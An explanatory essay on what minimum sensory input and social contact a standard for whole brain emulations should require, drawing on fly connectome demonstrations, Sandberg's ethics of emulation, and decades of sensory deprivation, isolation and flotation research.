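# Minimum sensory input and social contact for emulated minds: the evidence from sensory deprivation and solitary confinement

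## What a minimum standard for emulated minds would regulate

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, work out how its cells affect one another, and build a computer model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Such a copy could run without eyes, ears, a body or company for as long as the operator left the machine on. The closest human equivalents are confinement in the dark, silent rooms psychologists built for sensory deprivation experiments and in prison isolation cells. A minimum standard would require anyone who runs an emulation of a person or an animal to provide at least a stated amount of sensory input and social contact.

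### Emulation and simulation

A rule that covers only emulations has to distinguish them from simulations, though many people use the two words interchangeably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) does so with a definition that goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as the system it models, given the same inputs and starting point, however it produces them. An emulation gives the same outputs because it runs through the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

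Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write very much like the diarist. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist would either find the memory or report that it is missing. A standard for emulations therefore would not cover a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, however lifelike it is.

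The phrase "at some chosen level" is awkward for a drafter because experts disagree about whether a faithful copy needs only neurons and their connections or must go down to individual molecules, and about how much of the body it must include. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a baseline, the "minimal brain emulation", which sets requirements for features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the range of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. They also warn that a model can meet the baseline and still be a poor copy. If the standard let operators choose the level of detail, an operator could escape it by choosing a level finer than the model reaches and calling the model a simulation.

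A second gap is that the standard is meant to protect minds, but an inspector can examine only software. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a brain emulator, which is software, from a mind emulation, which is a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce the experience of having a mind. A workable rule has to cover brain models because some of them may be minds.

### Where senses and company would come from

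Scanning a brain does not copy the eyes, the skin or the person's surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system of three linked programs. The brain emulator sends and receives neural signals. A body simulator turns the outgoing signals into movements of a virtual body and sends sensory signals back, while an environment simulator keeps track of the virtual surroundings and changes them when the body acts. Engineers could also connect the brain emulator to a robot. Either way, someone has to build the parts outside the brain, pay for them and keep them running. Social contact also requires someone to interact with, such as another emulation in the same virtual room or a person outside who talks through it.

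Early projects may have little reason to provide rich surroundings or social contact, since a team that only wants test results can use a basic environment. Sandberg and Bostrom write that a first emulation needs a body and surroundings only to keep the brain working in the short term. They think embodiment and communication are important for longer runs, especially of human minds, and cite a 1966 study by Zubek and MacNeill as evidence that sensory or motor deprivation causes intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. They distinguish an "adequate" environment, which is good enough to activate and test the brain model, from a "convincing" one, which the emulated being could hardly tell from reality. By 2008, video game engines could probably provide an adequate environment. A human might adapt to it, they write, but would probably find it confining or understimulating.

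An emulation is in a low-input state when it is running but receives little or no sensory signal. During a pause, by contrast, the computer calculates nothing, and presumably nobody is there to be bored or frightened. A prisoner in isolation can still feel a heartbeat and a bed, and hear footsteps in the corridor. An emulation in a low-input state may sense none of these, and its subjective time may run faster or slower than clock time.

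### The flies of 2026

In March 2026 a video by the company Eon Systems drew wide attention. It shows a virtual fruit fly that follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust gathers on them, then walks on and eats. The company explains how this works in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, taken from a map of an adult fly's brain. The body, an existing model by other researchers, has 87 joints. The software passes signals between the brain and body every 15 milliseconds.

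People chose everything this fly senses. Contact with virtual sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly a virtual event drives a given neuron. They also feed in signals from a model of the fly's visual system, but these affect its behaviour so little that the company calls them somewhat "decorative". The brain model selects actions such as turning and walking forward, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Eon presents the result as a platform for research and demonstration, not as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour.

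On 3 September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a more complete wiring diagram, or connectome, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. The Janelia laboratory, which led the project, had shown the map to the public eleven months earlier in HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives the map's size as over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. It is also the first fly map in which an intact neck joins the brain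 and nerve cord, so researchers can trace a path from the eyes to the legs.

Anyone can download the map, and hobbyists did so at once. On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in the video game Minecraft whose actions depended on simulated activity in the new connectome. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) reports that over the next ten days or so, other people had their flies play the shooting game Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, park a car, slice kebab meat and post on LinkedIn. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) compared the Minecraft fly to episodes of the TV series Black Mirror.

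The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains are not conscious and that no flies are being tormented. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it had overtrained on one track and could not play others, which means it makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, a flexible program on top of the connectome produces the behavior, and the connectome is irrelevant. The connectome itself gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. The simple brain model that Eon started from fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same settings and scaling all connections by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error.

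These are good reasons to deny that anyone has copied a fly. They count against the models being conscious only if consciousness depends on something the models lack, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

The blogger Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but he is still uneasy. He sees sentience as a matter of degree. The pattern in the file came from a living animal, and he speculates that there is a small chance sentient software will one day descend from it. The lack of respect bothers him. He asks what people who do not take a fly's connectome seriously will do with a cat's, or a human baby's. He wants the hobbyists to begin practising some respect and gratitude, not to stop. His worry is more about habits than about harm to the fly, and a binding rule needs a stronger justification, but he is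 right that habits will form before the hard cases arrive.

### How far off are mice and humans?

Emulations of mouse and human brains are much further off than those of flies, at least judging by how much brain tissue has been mapped. The largest dense map of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues found in September 2025 covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is around 0.2% of the brain's volume, and the next projects aim for ten times as much. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its some 16,000 neurons. Recording brain activity is harder still. No method has captured 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm, and the best recordings in mice reach about 1%. Large computing clusters have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but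 these used simplified neurons and were not based on a map of any person's brain. A year later, Januszewski and Jain still described modelling the human brain as out of reach. Their own next steps are a zebrafish larva and a portion of a mouse brain.

Drafters may not have much time. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that the warning society gets depends on which capability matures last. If it is computing power, emulations of increasingly complex animals will appear one after another, and people can get used to them. If it is scanning or interpretation, powerful enough computers will already exist when that problem is solved, and the step from simple to complex brains could be quick. The present situation looks closer to the second case, at least for mice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain with simplified neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory. Four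 to seven of the largest graphics processors they mention would hold that, leaving aside the problem of moving data between them, but the brain data to store there is still missing.

### Sandberg's rule

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with the original animals, because the moral status of the emulations is uncertain. He argues that people should assume any emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. On this view, an experiment that would be wrong on a laboratory mouse would be just as wrong on an emulated one. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says it is obvious that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human. He adds that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged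 emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after.

The rule tells people how to act while they do not know whether emulations feel anything. Whether it holds up as an argument is a separate question. What it requires depends on the species being emulated. Scientists have bred and killed many millions of fruit flies, as Webb notes, so parity with a real fly would require very little of Eon or the hobbyists, even if their models were emulations. Parity with a mouse would require much more, and parity with a human being would rule out most of what a careless operator might do.

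### A floor, and four decisions

A floor is a minimum that whoever runs an emulation must meet, whatever the benefit of going below it. Suppose a laboratory wants to leave an emulated mouse without input for a week to study memory. Guidance would advise against this, but the laboratory could still decide for itself. A rule that weighs harms against benefits would let a committee approve the study if the likely value of the results outweighed the likely harm to the mouse. A floor would prohibit the study however valuable the results might be.

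A minimum standard would forbid some studies that would have done more good than harm. The argument for accepting this is that weighing harms against benefits in each case is likely to go badly. The operator who gains from a run is also the one best placed to play down the harm. An emulation with no virtual body may have no way to complain, and an operator with a saved copy can repeat the same mistake a thousand times at little cost. But if the standard is too low, it gives legal approval to bad treatment, and if it is too high, operators may prefer to delete their emulations.

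Two animal welfare codes offer a starting point. Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council set out the Five Freedoms in 1979, which are freedom from hunger, discomfort, pain and fear, and freedom to behave normally. Mellor and Reid introduced the Five Domains in 1994, which are nutrition, environment, health, behaviour and mental state. Both codes assume an animal with a body in a physical place, and a minimum standard for emulated minds would extend them to emulations that have neither.

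Drafters of a minimum standard have four decisions to make, and the first is what to require. They can easily specify an amount of sensory signal, but constant noise could meet that requirement, so they may also have to require pattern and change. For social contact, they have to decide whether a technician's daily status check counts.

The drafter must also decide whom the standard protects: how detailed a model must be to count as an emulation, which species to cover, and how to treat partial brains and the damaged emulations that Sandberg worries about.

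The third decision is how to measure compliance, including whether to use the emulated mind's time or outside time, and where in the system to measure. Visual signals entered the brain model of Eon's fly but hardly affected its behavior. An inspector who counted only incoming signals would have missed this and recorded that the fly could see.

A minimum standard would also regulate exceptions. Engineers will want to run a brain model without a body for a few seconds to find a fault, and some human emulations may ask to be left alone in the dark. The standard can allow such cases if it names them in advance. If a committee can add an exception whenever a study looks valuable enough, it is weighing harms against benefits instead of enforcing a minimum.

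## What sensory deprivation experiments found

Most of the evidence on sensory deprivation comes from experiments that psychologists ran between 1951 and the early 1970s. They put healthy volunteers in dark or featureless rooms, usually for between a few hours and two weeks. Researchers agree that most volunteers disliked the experience, but disagree about how much harm it does and which part of it is responsible.

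### The McGill experiment

Sensory deprivation research began at McGill University in Montreal under the psychologist Donald Hebb. According to Zubek's (1972) review of the field, *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, Hebb's group wanted to understand brainwashing, which had become a public worry because of the Korean War, and to find out why people who watch a radar screen for hours stop noticing things.

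Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, a thesis from Hebb's department, proposed that normal perception needs a continual supply of varied patterns from the senses, and that hallucinations may appear without it. The thesis starts with patients who had lost a source of sensation. Nearly 93% of 1,576 listed amputations had led to a phantom limb, and patients whose eyes were bandaged after cataract surgery sometimes became delirious and saw things. An emulation with no virtual body arguably has more in common with these patients than with a healthy student in a quiet room, since it would receive no signals from eyes or limbs.

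Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. *A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation* (Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) describes their set-up. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a lighted, partly soundproofed cubicle, with breaks to eat and use the toilet. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled touch, and the hum of fans and an air conditioner covered other sounds. Many of the students had hoped to use the quiet to plan their term's work. They slept at first, then grew bored, sang, whistled and became irritable. Many lasted only two or three days. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some quit after one day despite the pay, while others stayed for six.

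Zubek reports that the students scored poorly on verbal fluency, anagrams and arithmetic, though they could still repeat strings of digits and learn paired items. They also became easier to persuade. After hearing material in favour of psychic phenomena, they believed more strongly in ghosts and clairvoyance, and the change persisted two weeks after they left.

The hallucinations, which neither the students nor the researchers had expected, made the experiment famous. About two thirds of the students saw lights, dots or geometric shapes, and the other third saw whole scenes with people or buildings. Time mentions a hallucination of giant false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and a student who felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm.

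When students came out, the room seemed to move and objects seemed to change shape and size, but these distortions usually faded within about 30 minutes. Three of the researchers then spent six days in the same conditions. They saw walls bulge towards them and a colleague appear to shrink and grow, and some of the distortions took 24 hours to fade. In *The pathology of boredom*, Heron (1957) also reported childish emotional responses and altered brain waves, and concluded that "a changing sensory environment seems essential for human beings". If that is true, a minimum level of sensory input would be easy to defend.

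### Other laboratories found less

Many later laboratories used sensory deprivation, which means cutting stimulation as far as possible with darkness and silence. The McGill goggles and fans had instead produced perceptual deprivation, in which light and sound continue but without pattern or change.

The most extreme version of sensory deprivation was John Lilly's water tank. The volunteer floated in slowly moving water at about 34.5°C, wearing only a blackout mask, and tried not to move. Nobody managed much more than eight hours, according to Zubek, so the tank could not show what happens over days. (Flotation centres now sell a gentler version for relaxation.)

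At Princeton, Vernon and Hoffman kept volunteers in a dark, soundproof room for two days. The volunteers needed fewer attempts to memorise a list than before. Four of them, interviewed afterwards, reported none of the distortions that the McGill students had described. In later Princeton studies, volunteers became worse at walking along a rail, and after four days in the dark their sensitivity to pain had risen by 42%. After one day, they made up stories at least a third shorter than before, while a comparison group's stories stayed the same length. The psychologist Peter Suedfeld suggested that isolation doesn't affect or even improves performance on simple, well-practised tasks, but harms performance on open-ended ones. This fits many of the results, but as Zubek points out, it ignores how long people were isolated and in which way.

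Goldberger and Holt covered their volunteers' eyes with halved ping-pong balls and played them white noise. They explained the effects in psychoanalytic terms, arguing that isolation weakens a person's contact with reality, so dreamlike thinking crowds out logical thinking. Zubek thought this explanation accounted for only a small part of the findings.

No one reproduced the McGill reports of rooms that seemed to warp and colleagues who seemed to grow, although Zubek lists attempts in several countries, lasting from three hours to 14 days. He suspected that an unusual combination of procedure, personality and motivation at McGill had caused these effects, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

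Hallucinations did recur, but how often depended on how researchers defined them. Weinstein and colleagues, whose study Zubek describes, kept 71 people in darkness and silence for three days. When the researchers counted anyone who reported seeing lights, spots, patterns or objects, 74% had hallucinated. When they counted only images the person could not control, the figure fell to 23%, and when the image also had to seem real, at least at first, it fell to 2%.

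Some of these images may have little to do with long deprivation. HumRRO, a research office that worked for the US Army, had 80 trainees lie in the dark for ten minutes and then describe what they saw. Fifty-five said the things they saw appeared to be outside them, and 42 said they seemed real and not imagined. The researchers had told half the trainees that everybody sees things in the dark, and the other half that psychiatric patients do. The first half reported more images, and more complex ones. Expectation alone can have a large effect, as Orne and Scheibe argued in 1964. A cautious drafter would therefore probably not base a minimum for sensory input on hallucinations. The evidence about distress and thinking is better.

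### Four days in an Army cubicle

The largest controlled experiment was at the Presidio of Monterey in California. The Army wanted to know what captors could do to prisoners by isolating them, a practice that later came before the courts. HumRRO first tried the procedure on nine of its own staff. Two left early, one of them within an hour, and the rest did about as well on the tests as colleagues who had stayed outside. But the rooms didn't fully isolate the men, who could hear trucks, feel the air cool in the evening and see pinholes of daylight. All of them used these cues to keep track of time.

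For the full study, HumRRO built eight cubicles, each seven feet by nine, that let in no light and almost no sound. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) reports that 401 of 551 soldiers volunteered. The researchers picked 176 at random to spend four days in a cubicle and gave another 176 light duties on the base. The isolated men had a bed, a chemical toilet and a liquid diet, and could leave whenever they asked. Staff listened for trouble over an intercom but did not reply.

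All the isolated men called the experience unpleasant, and more than a third asked to leave early. The men grew more restless during the day as the week went on. Some could not stop frightening thoughts or could not tell whether they were awake. A few were convinced that someone was hiding in the room. Afterwards, half of the isolated men said they would volunteer again, compared with seven in eight of the comparison group. The isolated men did worse on complex mental tasks and better on simple ones, including a test of how alertly they responded to sounds. Propaganda swayed the less intelligent among them more easily. The comparison group saw images just as often and as vividly after a short time in the dark, which supports the ten-minute result.

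Isolation made the men more eager for meaningful sound, but meaningless noise annoyed them more than it annoyed the comparison group. At McGill, students asked to hear stock-market reports and sermons for children repeatedly. Zubek describes later Navy studies in which isolated recruits listened to stock-market reports for longer and longer over a week, while men living normally soon lost interest. Zubek also cites experiments at Pittsburgh in which people in the dark could press a button for lights or sounds. They seemed to want information more than complexity or change for its own sake. An operator who feeds random noise into an emulation to satisfy a signal quota would probably not meet this need.

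### One and two weeks at Manitoba

Zubek's laboratory at the University of Manitoba isolated people for up to 14 days, longer than almost anyone else. Its staff passed food and tests through a double hatch in the floor of the chamber. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a study from this laboratory when they argued that longer emulation runs need a body and communication.

Its most useful finding for setting a minimum is that removing the pattern from light and sound did more harm than removing light and sound altogether. After a week of perceptual deprivation, volunteers did worse at arithmetic, verbal fluency, abstract reasoning, spatial tasks and recognising figures. After a week of darkness and silence, volunteers given the same tests did worse only at remembering nonsense syllables.

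Brain recordings showed the same pattern. The laboratory measured alpha waves, a rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second at the back of the head that is strongest when a person is awake and relaxed. Zubek and Welch (1963), in *Electroencephalographic Changes after Prolonged Sensory and Perceptual Deprivation*, found that a week of unpatterned light and white noise slowed these waves significantly more than a week of darkness and silence. Zubek reports drops of 1.21 and 0.85 cycles per second, respectively.

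After 14 days of perceptual deprivation, the volunteers' brain waves had slowed by between 0.26 and 3.56 cycles per second. Some recordings still looked abnormal ten days after release. The volunteers also lost the motivation to study or do much else, for three and a half days on average and eight at most, and those whose brain waves slowed most tended to take longest to recover. It is hard to know what the slowing means, because it suggests a less alert brain, while the skin measurements at Princeton suggested that isolated people were more aroused than usual. Zubek admits that the two findings do not fit together well.

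When volunteers did calisthenics during a week of perceptual deprivation, almost all the problems with thinking and coordination disappeared, and the slowing of alpha waves fell from 1.21 to 0.60 cycles per second. Exercise did not increase the number who stayed. The laboratory also kept people completely still by day during a week of perceptual deprivation. They became worse at judging depth and at recognising that an object stays the same size as it moves away. Neither deprivation nor immobility alone had this effect. These results are some reason to require that an emulation have a virtual body that can move and feel itself moving, not only a camera feed.

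### Separating the ingredients

A person in one of these rooms loses stimulation, pattern, company and freedom to move at once. In 1969 Zubek, Bayer and Shephard tried to separate the effects of these losses in a seven-day experiment. One group lived normally. A second stayed in a small room with pictures, books, a radio, a television and visitors at set hours. A third stayed in the same room without visitors, with background music and a slide viewer instead of the radio and television. The researchers compared all three groups with people who had spent a week in perceptual deprivation.

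Confinement had more effect than expected. Even with television and visitors, it accounted for about half of the slowing in alpha waves, and loss of stimulation accounted for the rest. People who were only confined also reported restlessness, muddled thinking, vivid memories and experiences resembling hallucinations, though less often than people who were also deprived of stimulation. The decline on tests of thinking came almost entirely from the loss of sensory input. Taking away visitors added nothing to the change in brain waves and almost nothing to the decline in thinking. In a thesis from the same laboratory, *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, Harper (1973) sums up this stage of the research by calling social isolation relatively unimportant.

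A floor should still include social contact despite this result. The comparison lasted only a week, and the volunteers knew they would soon see their friends. They also had some contact during the experiment. Zubek notes that the Canadian experiments, among others, allowed a little talk between volunteer and experimenter throughout, and he describes a Soviet study that suggests even this matters. People who spent 15 days alone in a pressure chamber with no communication had higher levels of certain steroid hormones in their urine, a possible sign of stress. The rise did not appear when they could exchange some messages with the experimenters. In another Soviet study, three people spent 60 days in social isolation, and their breathing, blood pressure and heart rate began to change only after about the 20th day. Three people are too few to prove much, but a one-week experiment could not have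 detected changes that begin this late.

Confinement is hard to translate to emulated minds. The Manitoba room had a floor area of 45 square feet. Zubek wondered whether 200 square feet, or a window, would have removed the effect, but nobody had tested this. Since virtual space is easy to provide, a drafter could reasonably ask for plenty of it without waiting for such a test.

The senses also depend on more than pattern. In a series of studies that Harper reviews, the Manitoba laboratory covered one eye of each volunteer with a black patch and measured how well the other eye could detect flicker. That eye's performance dropped after three to six hours, then rose above normal and stayed there for as long as two weeks. A translucent patch, which removes pattern but lets in light, had no effect over three days. Darkness therefore causes some changes that loss of pattern does not, so a standard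 that required only pattern in one sense could miss changes caused by silence or darkness in another.

### Experiments that last minutes

Modern studies are much shorter. Lloyd and colleagues put 31 students in armchairs for 30 minutes with white noise in their ears and halved ping-pong balls over their eyes. The students reported running water, aeroplanes, birds, voices and a feeling of floating. But the researchers had told them that people often hear things in white noise, and asked them to report whatever they noticed. Students who reported more of these experiences also scored higher on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations.

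In 2009, Mason and Brady tested an even shorter period, 15 minutes in a dark anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb almost all sound. Their 19 volunteers had scored either very high or very low on proneness to hallucinations. Both groups reported more psychosis-like experiences than before they went in, and the high scorers reported more perceptual distortions than the low scorers. The study relied on questionnaires from very few people, and it doesn't show whether a longer stay would make the effects worse or whether people would get used to it.

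A 2014 study by Wilson and colleagues is often cited in discussions of sensory deprivation, though it involved none. People sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think, and many did not enjoy it. In one version they could press a button to give themselves an electric shock, which they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. Twelve of 18 men and six of 24 women pressed it at least once. This shows how much some people dislike having nothing to do, or perhaps how curious they were about the button, but it is not evidence that 15 minutes of boredom does any harm.

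### Who the volunteers were

Nearly all the older evidence comes from small groups of healthy young men, many of them paid. The McGill experiment had 22 male students, and Harper's had three groups of 12 men. The Army's sample was larger, at 176, but its members were aged 17 to 27, came from roughly the top 40% of the Army in intelligence, and had passed medical and psychiatric screening. By contrast, 27 of the 31 students in Lloyd and colleagues' study were women, and all 31 were aged 18 to 21. Culture may also matter. Zubek reports that about a third of North American volunteers quit, while few did in Japanese studies of one or two days. Few participants were children, old people or people with mental illness.

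The people who quit are a bigger problem for setting a limit. About a third quit whether the planned stay was two, four, seven or 14 days, so the quitting rate does not suggest an obvious maximum. Most test results also come only from those who stayed, and Myers and colleagues thought that for this reason their own results probably understated the effects on an unselected population. In a week-long Manitoba study of 31 men, the 18 who finished had no more adrenaline in their urine than men living normally. Among the 13 who quit, those who lasted past the second day showed a sharp rise before they left. An emulation that cannot ask to leave would have to go through the part of the experiment that these men avoided by quitting.

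## When reduced stimulation does no harm: consent, control and expectation

Float centres charge people $40 to $100 for about an hour of the darkness and silence that researchers once had to pay volunteers to endure. This business would be hard to explain if low stimulation were harmful in itself. An hour is much shorter than a week, but the customers also expect to enjoy themselves and can leave when they like. Psychologists have studied both of these differences.

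### An ordinary room with a panic button

The psychiatrist Martin Orne (1969) reports in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* that hallucinations in the early sensory deprivation experiments typically appeared about two thirds of the way through, whether the session lasted eight hours or three weeks. Darkness and silence alone could hardly produce that pattern. His group interviewed people who had taken part and found that they had known what kind of behaviour the researchers expected. The group then described such an experiment to people who had never been in one and asked them to guess how they would react. Their guesses closely resembled the published results.

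Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let a volunteer guess what the experimenter hopes to find, such as the paperwork, the equipment and rumours about the study. He thought that most volunteers want the experiment to work and act on cues they have barely noticed, and that they rarely fake anything on purpose.

In 1964 Orne and Karl Scheibe reproduced the cues of a sensory deprivation experiment without the deprivation. They told ten volunteers that they were in a "meaning deprivation" experiment. Staff gave each of them a physical examination, took a short medical history and had them sign a form releasing the experimenter from liability. A tray of syringes and emergency drugs stood nearby, supposedly as reassurance. The room was well lit and had a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and some optional sums. The researchers asked the volunteers to report anything strange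 over a microphone and showed them a red "panic button" that would bring immediate release. After telling them there was nothing to worry about, the researchers left them in the locked room for four hours.

A second group spent four hours in the same conditions, but without the examination, the form or the button. The researchers told them that they were controls for a sensory deprivation study. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) adds that these volunteers could knock on the window if they wanted to stop. If so, both groups could stop early, and the first group's way of doing so just looked more alarming.

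The panic-button group fared worse. The 1964 paper describes perceptual distortions, dulled thinking, anxiety, disorientation and restlessness in people who had sat in a lit room with food. These symptoms resembled the effects that earlier researchers had attributed to deprivation. *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) reports that the differences between the groups were significant at the .01 level, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time.

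### What survives

Orne writes that the experiment shows only what else could produce results similar to those of sensory deprivation, not what real deprivation does. He does not conclude that deprivation is harmless. He compares this with asking people to imagine taking a sleeping drug. They will predict that they would feel drowsy, but the drug still works.

Expectation most weakens the evidence from reports of strange sights and sounds, especially in short sessions. Volunteers in Mason and Brady's 15-minute study also had a panic button, which apparently nobody used, and Mind Hacks suggests that the button itself may have made them anxious. Expectation could also have affected the Army's comparison, because soldiers on light duties knew that nobody expected them to break down.

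Other findings are harder to attribute to expectation. At Manitoba, a week of goggles and noise impaired thinking more than a week of darkness and silence did. Both groups had presumably gone through much the same preparations, so it's harder to see how expectation could explain the difference. Expectation also seems fairly unlikely to explain the slowed brain waves, though it can affect physical measurements. In a lie-detector study that Orne describes, what students believed about liars, combined with whether they thought the machine had caught them, changed how strongly their skin responded to the next lie. But that skin response was brief, while the change in brain waves was still visible ten days after release.

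Orne also warned against applying laboratory results elsewhere, since people outside the laboratory are not trying to help an experimenter. So whether a student hallucinates or stays calm in an experiment is poor evidence of whether isolation drives prisoners mad.

The 1964 result has not replicated cleanly. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, followed the original procedure closely with ten volunteers in each group and found no significant difference on any measure. When they questioned the volunteers afterwards, people now thought well of reduced stimulation. They caution against treating situational cues as causes. But the result also fits Orne's theory, because a panic button should have less effect on volunteers who no longer believe that isolation makes people hallucinate. Neither study settles much,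 because a study of twenty people can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large for psychology.

### Suedfeld's case for boredom

By 1991 researchers had done a good deal of work to change the field's reputation, and much of it was Peter Suedfeld's. *Suedfeld's Research Involving Extreme & Unusual Environments*, a University of British Columbia page, describes research ranging from quiet rooms to solitary confinement in prisons. A publication list from the same university shows that in 1974 he used sensory deprivation to help people smoke less and to reduce their avoidance of snakes. In 1975 he published an article called "The benefits of boredom".

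He argues that the frightening stories about sensory deprivation describe too much stimulation rather than too little. In Discover's *Floating Away* he says that the prisoners whose treatment gave the subject its bad name suffered beatings and loud group harangues. He also counts the constant noise and light at McGill as overstimulation. According to the magazine, a 1997 analysis of well over 1,000 descriptions of sensory deprivation found that more than 90% of people had found it deeply relaxing. In the late 1970s his protégé Roderick Borrie gave the method a friendlier name, restricted environmental stimulation therapy, or REST (many researchers say "technique" instead of "therapy").

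Suedfeld is right that the McGill experiments did not cut stimulation to a minimum, and the Manitoba results support him in part. But "overload" seems too strong a word for a fan and translucent goggles. His argument also doesn't cover the dark, quiet Army cubicles that Myers and colleagues used, which every isolated man found unpleasant. That is hard to reconcile with 90% finding the experience relaxing unless the length and setting of the isolation matter a great deal.

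Nobody has a good account of why consent, control and expectation would prevent reduced stimulation from doing harm. In 1994 Suedfeld wrote that researchers had collected many facts without proposing and testing a theory to explain them, according to *Postcards from the edge of consciousness* in Nautilus.

### An hour in the pool

Most recent research on reduced stimulation uses flotation. By May 2024, 63 flotation studies had included 1,838 participants, about 29 per study. The most informative trials on safety come from one laboratory, the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

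Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, tested floating on 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders, 46 of whom also had major depression. They excluded anyone with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or active plans for suicide, among other conditions. Each participant floated once, for up to an hour, in a shallow pool of skin-temperature water salty enough to keep them afloat. Participants could get out at any time, talk to the experimenter over an intercom, and switch a small light on or off by waving an arm.

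Anxiety fell in all 50 participants. The average drop was 2.15 times the standard deviation of the changes. This is a very large effect, but the trial had no control group and everyone knew what the treatment was for. Forty-eight people stayed for the full hour. One of the two who left early had small cuts that stung in the salt water. Another participant had a panic attack that built up over the first 20 minutes, but she recovered and finished the session feeling serene. Hallucinations were rare, and people described them as pleasant colours and shapes.

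Twenty-four of the 50 participants kept the light on for most of the session and averaged two minutes of darkness, while the other 26 averaged 53 minutes. Anxiety fell by about the same amount in both groups. Feinstein and colleagues acknowledge that the control they gave participants, the introduction by a mental health professional and the constant monitoring may have made people feel safer and reduced the number of bad experiences.

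A later trial, *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (Garland, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), tested repeated sessions. It screened 1,715 people and randomly assigned 75 anxious and depressed adults to three groups of 25. The trial required high anxiety scores, so not all of the other 1,640 were excluded for being too fragile. One group floated for an hour a week for six weeks. A second could choose when to float and for how long, up to two hours. The third lay in a reclining chair in a dim, quiet room, which staff called a "float chair" so that the instructions would match. Staff tested everyone for drugs and alcohol before each session, which was sensible because several people have died in commercial tanks after using ketamine or alcohol.

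The people who could choose floated for an average of 75 minutes, compared with 53 minutes in the fixed-schedule pool group. They also completed more of their sessions (89%, against 85% in the other pool group and 74% in the chair), and fewer of them dropped out, but the differences in dropout could easily be due to chance. The trial recorded no serious adverse events during treatment. One participant attempted suicide several weeks after the sessions ended, which the researchers judged unrelated. Over 373 sessions, participants rated 79 experiences as moderately negative and 11 as extremely negative, but pleasant experiences were more common and more intense. Before they started, participants expected on average that the treatment would halve their symptoms, and Orne's work suggests that this expectation may have influenced what they reported.

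The comparison with the chair is the most informative part of these trials. In *Reduced Environmental Stimulation Therapy (REST) in methamphetamine use disorder* (Choquette, Garland and colleagues, 2025), patients from two residential addiction programmes tried both the pool and the chair, in random order, for up to an hour each. Of 75 people, 58 completed both sessions. Their average anxiety score fell almost equally in the pool (from 35.6 to 29.5) and the chair (from 35.3 to 29.3), so resting somewhere quiet, with reason to think it will help, seems to account for most of the drop in anxiety. The pool increased positive mood more than the chair did, and made people more aware of their heartbeat and breathing. One person had trouble breathing in the pool, got out early and left the study.

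This heightened awareness of the body limits what we can learn from flotation about an emulation with no virtual body, which would have no heartbeat or breathing to notice.

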